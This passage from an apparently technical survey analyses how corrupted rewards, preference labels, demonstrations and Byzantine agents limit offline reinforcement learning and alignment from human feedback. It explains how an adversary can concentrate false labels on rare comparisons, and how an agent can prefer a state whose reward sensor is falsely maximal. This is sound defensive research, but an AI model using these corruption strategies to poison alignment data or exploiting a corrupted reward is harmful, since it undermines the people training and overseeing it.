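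The rate under uniform coverage looks close to the scalar floor only when two factors in the theorem are left out. One is exp(√log(1/(2δε))), where δ is the failure probability. It grows more slowly than any power of 1/ε, but at ε = 1% and δ = 5% it is about 14, which raises the 0.01 in the table to 0.14. The other is e^(2L), where L bounds the length of a trajectory's feature vector and can be as large as √H. With L = √H and H = 100, this factor is about 500 million.

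In *A Unified Theoretical Analysis of Private and Robust Offline Alignment*, Zhou, Wu and Orabona (2025) criticize the 2024 results of Mandal and colleagues as either suboptimal or dependent on proofs with gaps. The rates above are from a version dated July 2026.

### Lower bounds for preference data

Mandal and colleagues present only upper bounds. In *Improved Bounds for Private and Robust Alignment*, Weng, He and Zhou (2025) borrow a lower bound from bandits, arguing that a learner who sees rewards knows more than one who sees only comparisons. This is not always true, because a Bradley–Terry label depends on the true mean rewards and so can be more informative than a very noisy reward.

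A direct argument, again not from the literature, gives a floor without this step. Suppose the data compare a standard answer with each of 20 alternatives equally often, and 19 of the alternatives are clearly worse. The remaining one wins either 60% or 40% of its comparisons, so its reward is either above or below the standard answer's by ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. Its comparisons make up 5% of the data, so with ε = 1% the adversary can turn a third of its wins in the 60% case into losses. The observed win rate is then 40% in both cases, and a learner that commits to one of the two answers loses 0.4 in one of them. For small ε the floor is about 2dε with d alternatives, so the dimension factor also appears in preference data.

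Labels also carry little information when one answer is much better than the other. An answer whose reward is higher by 5 loses only 0.7% of its comparisons. An adversary who controls 1% of the labels can erase all of these losses, and the learner then cannot distinguish a gap of 5 from a gap of 50. If the data compare an answer only with one whose reward is lower by R, corruption can hide a difference of order ε·e^R in the better answer's reward, as long as this difference is below about 1. If the learner also has an option whose known reward lies between the two possible values, it cannot tell which to choose. Some exponential dependence on the range of rewards is therefore unavoidable, and the lower bound from bandits does not include it.

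Weng and colleagues prove an upper bound on the loss that is linear in ε, with a factor of e^(2R), where R is now the largest possible reward, and a coverage factor for the target policy. They analyse an algorithm from *SquareχPO* (2025), whose earlier guarantee was of order √ε. Their Huber adversary can change only labels, so it can shift the winning probability of any comparison by at most ε, however rare the comparison is. The squared error is then of order ε², and the loss is of order ε. An adversary who chooses which labels to falsify can shift rare comparisons much further, so the loss is again of order √ε, for the same reason as in the game with θ.

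Sometimes no reward function can describe people's preferences, for instance when they prefer a to b, b to c and c to a. The goal is then to find a strategy for choosing answers that no other strategy beats more than half the time. As *SquareχPO* explains, such a strategy is a Nash equilibrium of a two-player game, so the loss is again an equilibrium gap.

### Preferences of several agents

*Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* combines games with preference data. Each comparison carries one label for each of n agents, and the adversary can alter a fraction ε of the comparisons. The agents' interests need not be opposed. The loss is the sum of what each agent could gain by changing only its own strategy.

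Under uniform coverage, the loss is nearly linear in ε and proportional to n, but the bound also includes a factor of e^H, which is about 10⁴³ when the horizon H is 100. If the data cover only an equilibrium and its one-agent deviations, the loss is of order n·H^(5/2)·d^(3/4)·√ε, times coverage factors. The algorithm estimates each agent's rewards, computes an optimistic and a pessimistic value for every joint policy, and returns the policy with the smallest estimated gap. Checking every joint policy is feasible only in tiny problems.

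A faster version aims for a *coarse correlated equilibrium*, in which a coordinator draws a joint plan at random and no agent can gain by deciding beforehand to ignore its part. The rate in ε stays the same, and the running time falls to slightly more than polynomial.

The paper proves no lower bound. It cites the lower bounds linear in ε for scalar rewards and leaves open whether a loss of order √ε is necessary under weaker coverage. The game with θ shows that this loss can be unavoidable when the adversary chooses what to corrupt. If only a small share of the comparisons depends on θ, the adversary can falsify every comparison that does, and a loss of order √ε remains even with good coverage constants.

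### Demonstrations

*Imitation learning* uses records of the states an expert encountered and the actions it took. The learner tries to do as well as the expert, and its loss is the expert's expected return minus its own. Zhang and colleagues asked whether imitation learning avoids the dimension factor in the offline lower bound.

The simplest method, *behaviour cloning*, picks the policy under which the recorded actions are most likely. False records can strongly affect this choice, because a single action with almost no probability under a policy greatly lowers the likelihood of the data under that policy. *Robust Imitation Learning from Corrupted Demonstrations* (Liu, Tang and colleagues, 2022) lets an adversary replace a fraction ε of the state-action pairs, with ε below one half. Its method splits the data at random into batches of at most 1/(3ε) pairs. It compares two policies by measuring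 how much better one fits each batch than the other, then taking the median over all batches. With 60,000 pairs and ε = 1%, there are about 1,800 batches of 33 pairs, and the 600 false pairs can affect at most a third of them. The method returns the policy with the best result in its least favourable comparison with another policy.

With N pairs and a finite set Π of candidate policies that includes the expert's, Liu and colleagues prove that the loss is, with high probability, at most of order

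(1/(1−γ)²)·√(log|Π|/N + τ),

where τ is the median score of the returned policy against its strongest rival. The score contains a term of order ε and whatever error the optimization leaves. With unlimited data and perfect optimization, the loss is therefore of order √ε/(1−γ)², with no factor of d. Liu and colleagues describe the method as robust at no statistical cost, which is true of the sampling term but not of τ. At ε = 1% and γ = 0.9 the remaining bound is 10, ignoring constants, which is the largest possible return if rewards are at most 1.

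A short calculation, not in the paper, improves the bound's √ε to ε when there are finitely many states and unlimited data. The learner copies the action frequencies recorded in each state. Falsifying a fraction ε of the pairs makes these frequencies wrong by at most 2ε on average over the states the expert visits. A wrong action lowers the return by at most 1/(1−γ), and an episode lasts about 1/(1−γ) steps, so the loss is at most 2ε/(1−γ)², which is 2 in the same example.

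No method can guarantee a loss much below the upper bound of 2. Suppose a car earns 1 at every step and meets a junction on 2% of its steps. One of the two turnings leads to a dead end, where the car earns nothing more, and the expert always takes the other. The adversary changes half of the recorded turns, which are 1% of all pairs, so that both turnings are equally common in the data. A learner that commits to the wrong turning earns about 8.5 instead of 10, a loss of about 1.5.

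The dimension factor disappears because the expert's behaviour determines which states are in the data. If a state is rare in the demonstrations, the expert rarely visits it, so a learner that otherwise copies the expert rarely reaches it either. The second factor of 1/(1−γ) remains because one mistake can ruin the rest of the episode.

Liu and colleagues tested a gradient-based version on four simulated robots, with up to 20% of the actions replaced by extreme or random ones. It performed almost as well as behaviour cloning trained on clean data. Ordinary behaviour cloning failed on the corrupted data, and more of that data did not help. The corrupted records were chosen at random, so these experiments do not test an attack that concentrates on a few critical states.

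### Policy evaluation

In policy evaluation, the dimension factor depends on how well the data cover the policy being evaluated. A later result concerns false rewards that occur at random.

*Adversarially-Robust TD Learning with Markovian Data* (Maity, 2025) studies *temporal difference learning*, which moves the estimated value of each state towards the observed reward plus the discounted estimate for the next state. As in Maity and Mitra's work on Q-learning, each reward has probability ε of being replaced by any number an adversary chooses. The adversary can therefore make the ordinary algorithm converge to any value function. Maity's robust version limits the lasting error to order ε, and a lower bound shows that an error term of this kind is unavoidable.

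## How much contamination makes learning impossible

As contamination rises, the earlier sections' lower bounds on performance loss increase until a policy learned from the data may be no better than a guess. In the simplest case, this happens when half the data are false. If the adversary can choose which records to falsify, 1% or less can be enough.

### When half the records are false

When ε = 1/2, an adversary can make any two environments, A and B, indistinguishable to the learner. In A, the adversary replaces each record with probability 1/2 by a record drawn from B, and in B it does the reverse. Each record is then equally likely to come from A's distribution or B's, so the learner's data has the same distribution in both environments. Agrawal and colleagues use this argument to show that a learner in a bandit cannot tell a good action from a bad one, however much data it has.

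Let B have the same transitions as A, but with every reward r replaced by 1 − r. A policy that earns V over H steps in A earns H − V in B, so the best policy in one is the worst in the other. Let D be the difference in value between the best and worst policies. For any policy, the losses in A and B add up to D, so one of them is at least D/2.

In the delivery robot example with H = 4, alternating between delivery and recharging earns 2 and never delivering earns 0, so D is 2. In the mirror-image world, a successful delivery earns 0 and every other action earns 1, so never delivering is best. With half of the log false, the robot loses at least 1 in one of the two worlds. It could achieve this bound by ignoring the log and tossing a fair coin to choose between the two policies.

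How suddenly learning fails depends on the noise in the true rewards. If the rewards never vary, like the robot's, learning succeeds as long as most of each action's records are uncorrupted. If they are randomly 0 or 1, the difference in mean reward that Huber's adversary can hide, ε/(1−ε), grows gradually, from 0.11 at 10% contamination to 0.67 at 40% and 0.96 at 49%.

### Why offline learning usually fails sooner

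Learning can be impossible even when most records in the dataset are correct, if the corrupted ones can be concentrated on one state-action pair. The following calculation does not come from a published source. Suppose a state-action pair makes up a fraction ν of the dataset, and its reward is either always 1 or always 0, but the learner does not know which. The learner can also choose an action with a known reward of 0.5.

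In either case, the adversary changes half of the pair's rewards, so that its records contain equal numbers of 1s and 0s. If the pair makes up a fraction ν of the dataset, the adversary must change a fraction ν/2 of all records. For example, with 50 equally sampled pairs and 100,000 records, about 2,000 records (2%) belong to the pair. Changing about 1,000 of them, or 1% of the dataset, makes them useless for telling the two cases apart. A learner that commits to one action then loses 0.5 per step in one of the two cases.

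If all the data concern one pair, ν is 1 and the threshold is again one half. With more pairs, the learner needs an honest majority among the records of every pair that matters. How hard this is to break depends on what the adversary can do:

| The adversary can | Contamination needed, in general | With ν = 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the false rewards, but not which records they fall on | 1/2 | 50% |
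| Add records of its choice, as in Huber's model | ν/(1+ν) | 2% |
| Replace rewards of its choice | ν/2 | 1% |

Making learning impossible takes about twice as many false records when they are added to the dataset as when they replace true ones, because the true records stay and the false ones have to match their number.

The same attack improves the constant in the dHε lower bound. The proof of that bound changes the data in only one of two environments, but an adversary that changes the data in both can hide a difference twice as large. With 20 equally sampled actions and 1% corruption, a learner that commits to one action can then lose 0.2 per step instead of 0.1. A learner that picks the action with the highest observed average reward can lose at most 0.2 per step, so the upper and lower bounds now match for this learner.

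The offline guarantee of Zhang and colleagues under uniform coverage requires ε ≤ ξ, since beyond that the adversary can rewrite every record of the rarest state-action pair. In the tabular case, the calculation above lowers the threshold to ξ/2, because rewriting half of those records makes it impossible to tell which of two opposite values is correct. With 2,500 states and four actions, ξ is at most 1/10,000, so one false record in 20,000 is enough to prevent learning that pair's value.

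With general linear features, learning can still be possible when the guarantee's condition, ε ≤ ξ, fails. Suppose every feature vector is either (0.9, 0.1) or (0.9, −0.1), with equal probability. Then ξ is 0.01, so the condition fails at 2% contamination. But every record carries some information about the second feature's weight. If the rewards have no noise, the true weights are the only ones that fit 98% of the records, and the learner can find them. In a table, by contrast, a small ξ always means that few records concern some state-action pair.

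The threshold also matters only for state-action pairs that a good policy uses. For rewards between 0 and 1, the pessimistic learner's guarantee of 2ε/ν(a*) is nontrivial when ε is below ν(a*)/2. If the best action makes up half of the data, this limit is 25%.

### Limits that come from the algorithm

Some algorithms' guarantees stop holding at contamination levels where learning is still possible. The filtered policy gradient method of Zhang and colleagues uses SEVER, which discards data points that have an unusually large influence on the fit. Its guarantee holds only while the contamination in an iteration is at most an absolute constant c. They do not give a value for c, but one step of the proof assumes that ε is at most 1/16, or about 6%.

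SEVER draws a random cut-off in each round and discards the points above it. The proof shows that, on average, it discards at least as many false points as true ones, provided that enough true points remain. At ε = 1/16, the proof guarantees that SEVER discards at most 5/16 of the data with probability at least 3/4. With more contamination, the proof no longer guarantees that enough true points remain.

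The problem itself does not suddenly become harder at this level of contamination. The minimum loss in the three-state example is ε/2 of the largest possible return, or only about 3% at ε = 1/16. Ordinary natural policy gradient has no such cut-off when the false rewards lie between 0 and 1, and its guarantee weakens as ε grows.

The limit also applies to each iteration separately, so an adversary can concentrate its corruption in some of them. By corrupting 1% of all episodes, it can exceed the limit of 1/16 in up to 16% of the iterations. The damage in those iterations is finite because the algorithm caps the length of the fitted weight vector.

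The median tolerates more contamination, because it stays within the range of the true records as long as fewer than half of all records are false. Once half are false, the adversary can move it anywhere. Agrawal and colleagues prove that the median of corrupted Gaussian rewards stays close to the true mean, up to an unavoidable bias, for any ε below one half. They contrast this with earlier guarantees for robust mean estimators, which require ε to be at most 1/7 or 1/15.

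But the median can differ from the mean when the distribution is asymmetric. For example, a reward that is 1 with probability 0.3 and 0 otherwise has a median of 0 but a mean of 0.3. A learner that takes a separate median for every state-action pair also needs fewer than half of each pair's records to be false, so the threshold is again ν/2.

### Gaps too small for the level of contamination

Well below one half, contamination can already hide the gap between a problem's best actions, as in the section on heavy-tailed rewards. The threshold of 0.025 for Gaussian rewards at ε = 1% is one value of a formula by Agrawal and colleagues. If the variance is 1, Huber's adversary can hide any gap up to

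2Φ⁻¹(1/(2(1−ε))),

where Φ⁻¹(p) is the value that a standard Gaussian variable stays below with probability p. (The introduction to their paper prints this formula with a misplaced bracket, which would make the gap negative.)

The formula comes from a lower bound on how often a learner must try each worse action. If an algorithm's regret grows more slowly than any positive power of the number of rounds T, on every problem of this type and against every choice of false rewards, then it must try each worse action at least about (log T)/k times when T is large, where k measures how different the two actions' data still look after the adversary has made them as similar as it can. If the gap is small enough for the adversary to hide completely, k is zero, and no number of tries proportional to log T is enough.

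Without corruption, k is half the square of the gap, so it grows without limit as the gap widens. Corruption keeps k at or below (1−2ε)·log((1−ε)/ε) however wide the gap is, because the adversary can always use the swap from the majority argument with a smaller budget. This limit comes from a short calculation that is not in the paper. The last column of the table gives log T divided by this limit for T = 10,000. These figures are rough because the underlying bound holds exactly only as T tends to infinity.

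| ε | Largest gap the adversary can hide, in standard deviations | Tries of each worse action needed, however wide the gap |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 0.025 | 2 |
| 10% | 0.28 | 5 |
| 25% | 0.86 | 17 |
| 40% | 1.9 | 114 |
| 45% | 2.7 | 459 |
| 50% | Any gap | No number is enough |

Agrawal and colleagues simulate three actions with average rewards of 0.8, 0.9 and 1 and a standard deviation of 0.5. The best two are 0.2 standard deviations apart, so by their formula the adversary can hide the difference once ε reaches about 7%. The simulations use ε = 1%, where the gap is eight times the largest one the adversary could hide.

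If contamination of one half cannot be ruled out, the last row of the table may apply. Agrawal and colleagues conclude that regret of order log T is impossible unless the learner is given an upper bound on ε strictly below one half.

### When whole agents are corrupt

The threshold rises again if the false records come from a few identifiable sources. In distributed reinforcement learning, many agents explore copies of the same environment and report to a central server. Computer scientists call an agent *Byzantine* if it may send arbitrary messages, a term from a 1982 paper by Lamport, Shostak and Pease. *Byzantine-Robust Online and Offline Distributed Reinforcement Learning* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) studies the case where a fraction α of m agents may collude and report anything. The unit of contamination is therefore an agent and all its data.

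For each quantity that the server wants to estimate, every agent sends an average and the number of samples behind it. The server then combines the reports:

1. It reduces the largest sample counts to the (2αm+1)-th largest, so that a corrupt agent can't gain weight by claiming an enormous sample.
2. It draws an error range around each agent's average, which is narrower for larger samples.
3. It finds the largest group of agents whose ranges all share a common point.
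4. It averages the reports of that group, weighted by their reduced sample counts.

The method works for any α below one half, as long as at least 2αm+1 agents report some data. Chen and colleagues call this breakdown point optimal. If five of ten agents are corrupt, they can behave exactly like honest agents in the mirror-image environment, and the server can't distinguish the two groups.

The guarantees for reinforcement learning require a larger share of agents to be honest. Online, α may be at most (1/3)(1 − 1/m), and offline it must be below 1/3. The online limit matches the requirement that the (1−α)m honest agents be able to supply all 2αm+1 reports themselves, since corrupt agents may send nothing. With ten agents, three can be corrupt, because seven reports are then needed and the seven honest agents can supply them.

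This limit seems to come from the method. Suppose four of ten agents are corrupt and the six honest agents have plenty of data on every state-action pair. The honest agents' estimates are nearly the same, and at most four agents can send false ones, so any value on which five agents agree must be close to the truth. The server can therefore still learn, even if the corrupt agents send nothing.

Below the threshold, the loss vanishes as data accumulate, even with 30% of the agents corrupt. Online, Chen and colleagues prove that the total regret of the honest agents over K episodes each is at most of order

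(1 + α√m)·H²S·√(AmK),

so the average loss per episode shrinks like 1/√K. There is no floor because honest agents' averages move closer together as their samples grow, and a corrupt agent has to stay close to them to avoid exclusion. With ten agents, three of them corrupt, 10,000 samples each and a standard deviation of 0.5, the error in an average is about 0.004, ignoring constants. A hundred times as much data reduces it to 0.0004. If the server instead pooled all the records and forgot who sent them, false rewards in 30% of them could shift an average by as much as 0.3, however large the sample.

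In offline learning, poor coverage can still cause a loss that more data does not remove. Chen and colleagues' bound contains a term for state-action pairs that the comparison policy visits but too few honest agents have sampled. An honest agent's data on a pair count towards the guarantee only if at least 2αm+1 honest agents have sampled that pair. With three corrupt agents out of ten (α = 0.3, m = 10), all seven honest agents must have sampled it. Chen and colleagues' remark that their bound has no term that persists as data accumulate is true only if every pair the comparison policy visits meets this condition.

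Recent work extends these results to Q-learning and to networks without a central server. *Robust Federated Q-Learning with Almost No Communication* (2026) gives a guarantee with finite data for Q-learning shared among agents, when a small fraction of them know everything about the system and act arbitrarily. Without a central server, each agent hears only from its neighbours, so an agent with three neighbours, two of them corrupt, faces a dishonest majority even if nearly all the other agents in the network are honest.

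Earlier methods for such networks reached only approximately correct values. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Distributed Multi-Agent Q-Learning* (2026) proves convergence to the optimal values when the adversary attacks the links between agents, a restricted form of the Byzantine model. Agents check incoming information against messages that have travelled over two links. *Fully Byzantine-Resilient Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (2026) identifies two sources of error in earlier methods: some false messages pass the filter, and the filter creates an imbalance when one agent rejects another's messages but not the other way round. Its algorithm removes both sources, so the agents' value estimates converge to what they would be without an attack.

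### When the same states always give false rewards

More data cannot help when a sensor fails in the same way every time. *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel* (Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues, 2017) gives the example of a household robot whose reward sensor short-circuits in the shower and always shows the maximum. Every reward recorded in the shower is false, so contamination there exceeds the threshold of one half even if the robot spends only 1% of its time in it.

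In their model, each state has a true reward between 0 and 1, and a fixed corruption function turns it into the reward the agent observes. Their no-free-lunch theorem assumes that possible rewards are evenly spaced from 0 to 1, that the true reward can be any function of the state, and that the corruption can be any function of the state and the true reward. Under these assumptions, every policy's worst-case regret is at least half the highest worst-case regret of any policy. Learning from observations can therefore reduce an agent's worst-case regret to no less than half that of the worst policy.

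The proof uses the mirror image from the majority argument. For every environment, there is another in which each true reward r becomes 1 − r and the corruption function changes to keep the observed rewards the same. An agent behaves identically in both, and its two regrets sum to the difference between the best and the worst policy. The robot should avoid the shower if the shower's high reward is false, but it can't tell from its observations whether that reward or the one for baking cakes is false.

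Some learners still fail when the number of corrupt states is limited. Everitt and colleagues next assume that at most q states are corrupt, that the agent can reach every state and stay there, and that high rewards are common. They study two Bayesian agents, which start with a probability for each possible environment and update those probabilities as they make observations. One maximises the observed reward, while the other uses the observed reward only as evidence and maximises the expected true reward.

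Both agents can still do almost as badly as possible. Suppose 100 states have observed rewards of 0.01, 0.02 and so on up to 1, and two of them may be corrupt. An agent that settles in the state with an observed reward of 1 may actually receive 0.01 per step, while the state with an observed reward of 0.01 has a true reward of 1. The average loss is then 0.99 per step, even though 98% of the observed rewards are correct. For the second agent, the result holds for nearly every choice of starting probabilities, because the agent usually ends up preferring a single state.

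An agent can reduce the damage by picking at random among options that look good instead of always taking the best-looking one. Everitt and colleagues propose this method, called *quantilisation*. In the example, an agent could pick one of the 20 states with the highest observed rewards and stay there. At most two of the 20 are corrupt, and the others have rewards of at least 0.81, so the expected loss, by direct calculation, is at most about 0.2 per step. This works because good states far outnumber corrupt ones.

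Richer data can eliminate the loss. In ordinary reinforcement learning, an agent learns a state's reward only by visiting it, so a reliable sensor in the laboratory cannot check the reward in the shower. Everitt and colleagues consider *decoupled* feedback, which lets the agent learn about one state's reward while in another. For instance, a person in the laboratory might evaluate a recording of the shower, or the agent might infer what people value from their actions or from stories.

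Suppose that at most q states give false feedback. Everitt and colleagues prove that the agent can learn every true reward if, for each state, at least one of two conditions holds:

- The agent can observe the state's reward from a state that is known to be safe.
- The agent can observe it from more than 2q states, so a majority vote gives the right answer.

The agent must also be able to reach every state from every other. The average regret of the Bayesian agent that maximises true reward then tends to zero. In the proof, the agent moves at random until it has seen every combination of observing and observed state, so the time limit is very long. With ten states, four actions and an average of at most five steps between any two states, it is about 21 billion steps.

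The majority vote works only if errors depend on where the agent receives the feedback. If a human evaluator misjudges the shower in the same way wherever the agent is, every observation gives the same false value. Everitt and colleagues note that handling such systematic human errors probably requires different assumptions.

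## Returning several candidate policies, or adding trusted data

When half of the relevant records are false, no algorithm can reliably identify one good policy. But if the data support only a few explanations, a learner can return one policy for each, and a small amount of trusted data can then show which explanation is right.

### Short lists for averages

Charikar and colleagues study datasets in which only a fraction α of the points are real, where α may be far below one half. The real points come independently from one distribution, and an adversary who has seen them chooses the rest. In *list-decodable learning*, which Balcan, Blum and Vempala introduced in 2008 for clustering, the algorithm returns several answers and succeeds if at least one is accurate. In *semi-verified learning*, it returns one answer but also receives k points verified to come from the real distribution.

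Suppose a quarter of the points are real and the dataset forms four equally large clusters, far apart. Any of the four could be the real data, so a list of three averages leaves out one possibility. In general, if a fraction α of the points is real, the list needs about 1/α entries.

For estimating a mean, a list of order 1/α candidates is also enough. If the real data have a standard deviation of at most σ in every direction, the algorithm of Charikar and colleagues returns such a list, and with high probability one of the candidates is within order σ√(log(2/α)/α) of the true mean. This bound does not depend on the number of dimensions, and for α = 1/4 it is about 2.9σ, ignoring constants. If the adversary can also choose which real points to replace, the bound grows by a factor of at most 1/√α.

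A slower procedure from the same work shows why the list can be so short. Take α = 1/4 again, and call a set of points stable if it contains at least a quarter of the dataset and its average is close to the average of every part of it that contains at least 1/32 of the dataset. The procedure collects stable sets, any two of which share at most 1/32 of the dataset, until it can find no more. It can collect at most eight. The real points normally form a stable set, so they must share at least 1/32 of the dataset with one of the collected sets. The average of the shared points is close to the averages of both sets, so the collected set's average is close to that of the real points.

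Making the list longer hardly improves its accuracy. Charikar and colleagues prove that in d dimensions, even if the real data are Gaussian, a list of 2^(d−1) candidates can miss the true mean by a fixed multiple of σ with probability at least one half. The multiple is 0.22 for α = 1/4, so in 30 dimensions a list of half a billion candidates can still be off by 0.22σ.

About log m verified points are enough to choose among m candidates, so a list-decodable learning algorithm can be turned into a semi-verified one. Conversely, one can run a semi-verified algorithm that needs k verified points on about (1/α)^k random groups of k untrusted points. At least one group is likely to be entirely real, so the results form a valid list. With α = 1/4 and k = 5, the list has about a thousand entries.

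Untrusted data can replace many verified points when the dimension is high. In 10,000 dimensions, a learner that only averages verified points needs about 1,200 of them to reach an error of 2.9σ, while one that also has a list of candidates from the untrusted data needs only a handful. Charikar and colleagues show that a single verified point can be enough for a rough answer when the loss depends on a data point only through a weighted sum of its features. High accuracy still requires many verified points. In 100 dimensions with α = 1/4, an error below 0.22σ takes at least 49, however much untrusted data the learner has.

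### Regression when most records are false

Robust value iteration fits a linear function at every step, so a version that returns a list of policies would need a regression method that returns a list of functions. *List-Decodable Linear Regression* (Karmalkar, Klivans and Kothari, 2019) and *List Decodable Learning via Sum of Squares* (Raghavendra and Yau, 2019) independently gave the first such methods that run in polynomial time.

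Karmalkar and colleagues also show how the features must be spread for a short list to exist. Suppose a linear function fits the true records exactly, and the whole dataset splits into groups, each containing at least a fraction α of all records and each fitted exactly by some linear function. There are at most 1/α groups, so one of them contains at least a fraction α of the true records. The group's function and the true function agree on these records. Two different linear functions agree only on feature vectors perpendicular to the difference between their weights. The two functions must therefore be the same if, for every direction, fewer than a fraction α of the true feature vectors are perpendicular to it.

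This condition is called *anti-concentration*. Karmalkar and colleagues prove that it suffices even when the data do not split neatly into groups, and that it cannot be relaxed in general. Their counterexample (given here with a slip in the printed formula corrected) uses d features that are independent coin tosses, each 0 or 1. The true label equals one of the features, but the adversary reverses the labels in half of the records. The labels then look like coin tosses unrelated to any feature, and each feature matches them half the time. The right feature cannot be identified from the data, so the list needs d entries even though half of the records are true.

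Gaussian features satisfy the condition for every α, because almost none of them are exactly perpendicular to a given direction. *Efficient Certificates of Anti-Concentration Beyond Gaussians* (2024) extends list-decodable regression to a wider class of distributions. A table always violates the condition when α is below one half, because each record has a 1 for its own state-action pair and zeros elsewhere, so it is perpendicular to every other pair's direction. With 20 equally common pairs, 95% of the records are perpendicular to any given pair's direction.

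Noise in the labels also makes these methods harder to use for policies. If the noise has standard deviation s, Karmalkar and colleagues' error is about s/α, and Raghavendra and Yau's is of order s/α^(3/2). A reward that is 0 or 1 with equal probability has s = 0.5, so with α = 1/4 the first bound is 2. Guessing zero for every weight is at least as good, since the true weight vector has length at most 1 in this setting. In value iteration, each label also includes the value of a random next state, which adds noise.

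The running times are also far too long to be practical. For Gaussian features, Karmalkar and colleagues' algorithm runs in time polynomial in the dimension, but the exponent is of order 1/α⁸, which is 65,536 for α = 1/4. The size of Raghavendra and Yau's list does not depend on the dimension, but it grows as the noise shrinks. In their example, with α = 1/4, weights of length 1 and noise of 10⁻⁷, the formula for the list's size gives about five billion candidates, using natural logarithms and ignoring constants.

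### From lists of functions to lists of policies

There appears to be no published list-decodable theorem for general Markov decision processes. A simple version for linear MDPs can be built by combining the regression results with value iteration, though this construction does not come from the literature. At the last step of the episode, list-decodable regression returns about 1/α value functions. The learner uses each one to label the records of the previous step and runs the regression again, which gives about 1/α more functions each time. If the features satisfy the condition above and the noise is small, at least one path through this tree of choices is accurate at every step.

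The list then has about (1/α)^H policies. With α = 1/4 and a horizon of 10, that is about a million. This doesn't prove that a list must grow exponentially with the horizon, since a better method might detect that some paths are inconsistent with one another.

In a problem with one state and 20 actions, the learner can list the 20 policies that each repeat one action. This list always includes the best policy, and making it requires no data. The lower bounds that compare two environments also no longer apply if the learner may return two policies. In the five-state tree, for example, one policy would repeat the visible pair and the other the hidden pair. But a tabular problem with S states and A actions has A^S deterministic policies, so a list of all of them soon becomes useless as S grows.

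### A thousand decisions with two explanations each

When a problem involves many separate decisions, a list of candidate policies may have to be unreasonably long to guarantee that it includes a good one. In another example that is not from a published source, a hospital treats 1,000 equally common kinds of patient and has two treatments. For each kind of patient, one treatment always succeeds and the other always fails, but which one succeeds varies from kind to kind. An adversary reverses half of the outcomes recorded for each treatment with each kind of patient, so every treatment appears to succeed half the time.

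The records now fit all 2^1000 ways of assigning the better treatment. Suppose coin tosses had decided the true assignment. Any fixed policy would then be right for about half of the kinds of patient. For m kinds, Hoeffding's inequality limits the probability that it is right for a fraction of at least 1/2 + c to exp(−2c²m). A list of L policies contains one this good with probability at most L·exp(−2c²m). To include one for every possible assignment, the list needs at least

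L ≥ exp(2c²m)

entries. Getting 60% of the 1,000 choices right takes a list of about 485 million policies, and getting 75% right takes about 10⁵⁴. Two policies are enough to get half of them right, since one can list any policy together with its opposite. Tossing a coin for each patient does equally well on average without any list.

As with a single rare state-action pair, the adversary needs to falsify only half of the relevant records. If these 1,000 kinds of patient make up 2% of a national database and the learned policy is for a clinic that treats only them, the adversary needs to falsify 1% of the database. Returning a list of policies therefore does not generally remove the floor, even when 99% of the records are true.

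Each record in this example concerns a single decision. Nothing connects the true records for one kind of patient with those for another, so the adversary can create a separate ambiguity for each kind, and the numbers of possibilities multiply across kinds. By contrast, a short list is possible for a Gaussian mean because each true data point carries information about every coordinate.

In *List Learning with Attribute Noise*, Cheraghchi, Grigorescu and colleagues (2020) prove a similar result for classification. Here the labels are correct, but random noise flips each feature at an unknown rate. If two features usually agree, the data can look the same whether the noise affects one or the other. With n features there can be about n/2 such pairs, each with two explanations. When the label is the majority vote of half of the features, or depends on whether their sum is odd, every adequate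 list of candidate classifiers must be exponentially long in n.

### When whole sources are false

The learner can return a short list of policies that includes a good one if each source is either honest or dishonest throughout. Suppose ten hospitals each submit complete records for all 1,000 kinds of patient, and only three hospitals are honest. If the learner derives one policy from each hospital's records, the list of ten is certain to contain a good policy, even if 70% of the records are false.

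With many hospitals, the learner can shorten the list by grouping hospitals that agree, an approach similar to the stable sets of Charikar and colleagues. Suppose at least αN of the N hospitals are honest, and each honest hospital has enough data to estimate every treatment's average outcome within r.

1. Find αN sources whose estimates all lie within 2r of one another for every treatment and kind of patient.
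2. Add the policy of one of these sources to the list, and remove the whole group.
3. Repeat until no such group remains.

The list has at most 1/α entries because the groups do not overlap. When the procedure stops, fewer than αN honest sources remain ungrouped, since otherwise they would form another group. So at least one group contains an honest source, and every estimate in that group is within 3r of the truth. A policy that picks the treatment with the higher estimate loses at most 6r per patient. As the honest sources collect more data, r and this loss both tend to zero.

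With ten hospitals, three of them honest, the list has at most three policies, compared with the hundreds of millions needed when the adversary can falsify individual records. The grouping also works for longer decision problems if each source estimates the total future reward of every action, though the loss bound then grows by a factor of the horizon. Every honest source has to cover all the states that matter. If each hospital treated only one kind of patient, each kind would again have its own ambiguity.

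### Learning among dishonest users

Most published work on dishonest sources in bandits looks for a single answer and limits the number of dishonest agents. *Byzantine-Resilient Decentralized Multi-Armed Bandits* (2023) shows that agents can do better than they would by learning alone if each has at least 3f + 1 neighbours, where f is an upper limit on the number of corrupt agents. More than two thirds of each agent's neighbours are then honest. *Robust Decentralized Multi-armed Bandits* (2025) limits the share of corrupt agents within each agent's communication range and shows that their influence can then disappear completely. Dubey and Pentland (2020), in *Private and Byzantine-Proof Cooperative Decision-Making*, assume that dishonest agents corrupt their messages according to Huber's model. In reinforcement learning, Chen and colleagues' method for combining agents' reports also requires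 an honest majority.

An agent that can observe its own rewards doesn't need an honest majority, because those rewards are trusted data. *Robust Multi-Agent Multi-Armed Bandits* (2020) lets malicious agents recommend any action. The honest agents try out the recommendations and learn whom to ignore. Cooperation reduces their regret if there are few malicious agents compared with the number of actions. *Competitive Collaborative Learning*, by Awerbuch and Kleinberg, requires only that a constant fraction of users be honest. These users may have different tastes, as long as they form groups that agree. The time needed to reduce an honest user's average regret to any chosen small constant grows only as a power of the logarithm of the problem's size.

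How much the dishonest majority costs is clearest in Christiano (2016), in *Collaborative Prediction with Expert Advice*. Each of N users repeatedly chooses one of M experts to follow, then sees how well every expert did and may post the results publicly. Dishonest users can post anything. If a fraction α of users, below one half, are honest and the same expert suits them all, the regret of a typical honest user over k decisions is of order

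√(k·(log M/(αN) + log(1/α))).

A user learning alone would have regret of order √(k·log M). With a million experts and 1,000 users, of whom 100 are honest, log M is 13.8 and the sum in the formula is 2.4. Cooperation therefore reduces the number of decisions needed for a given average regret to about a sixth of what a lone user needs, even though 90% of the users may be lying.

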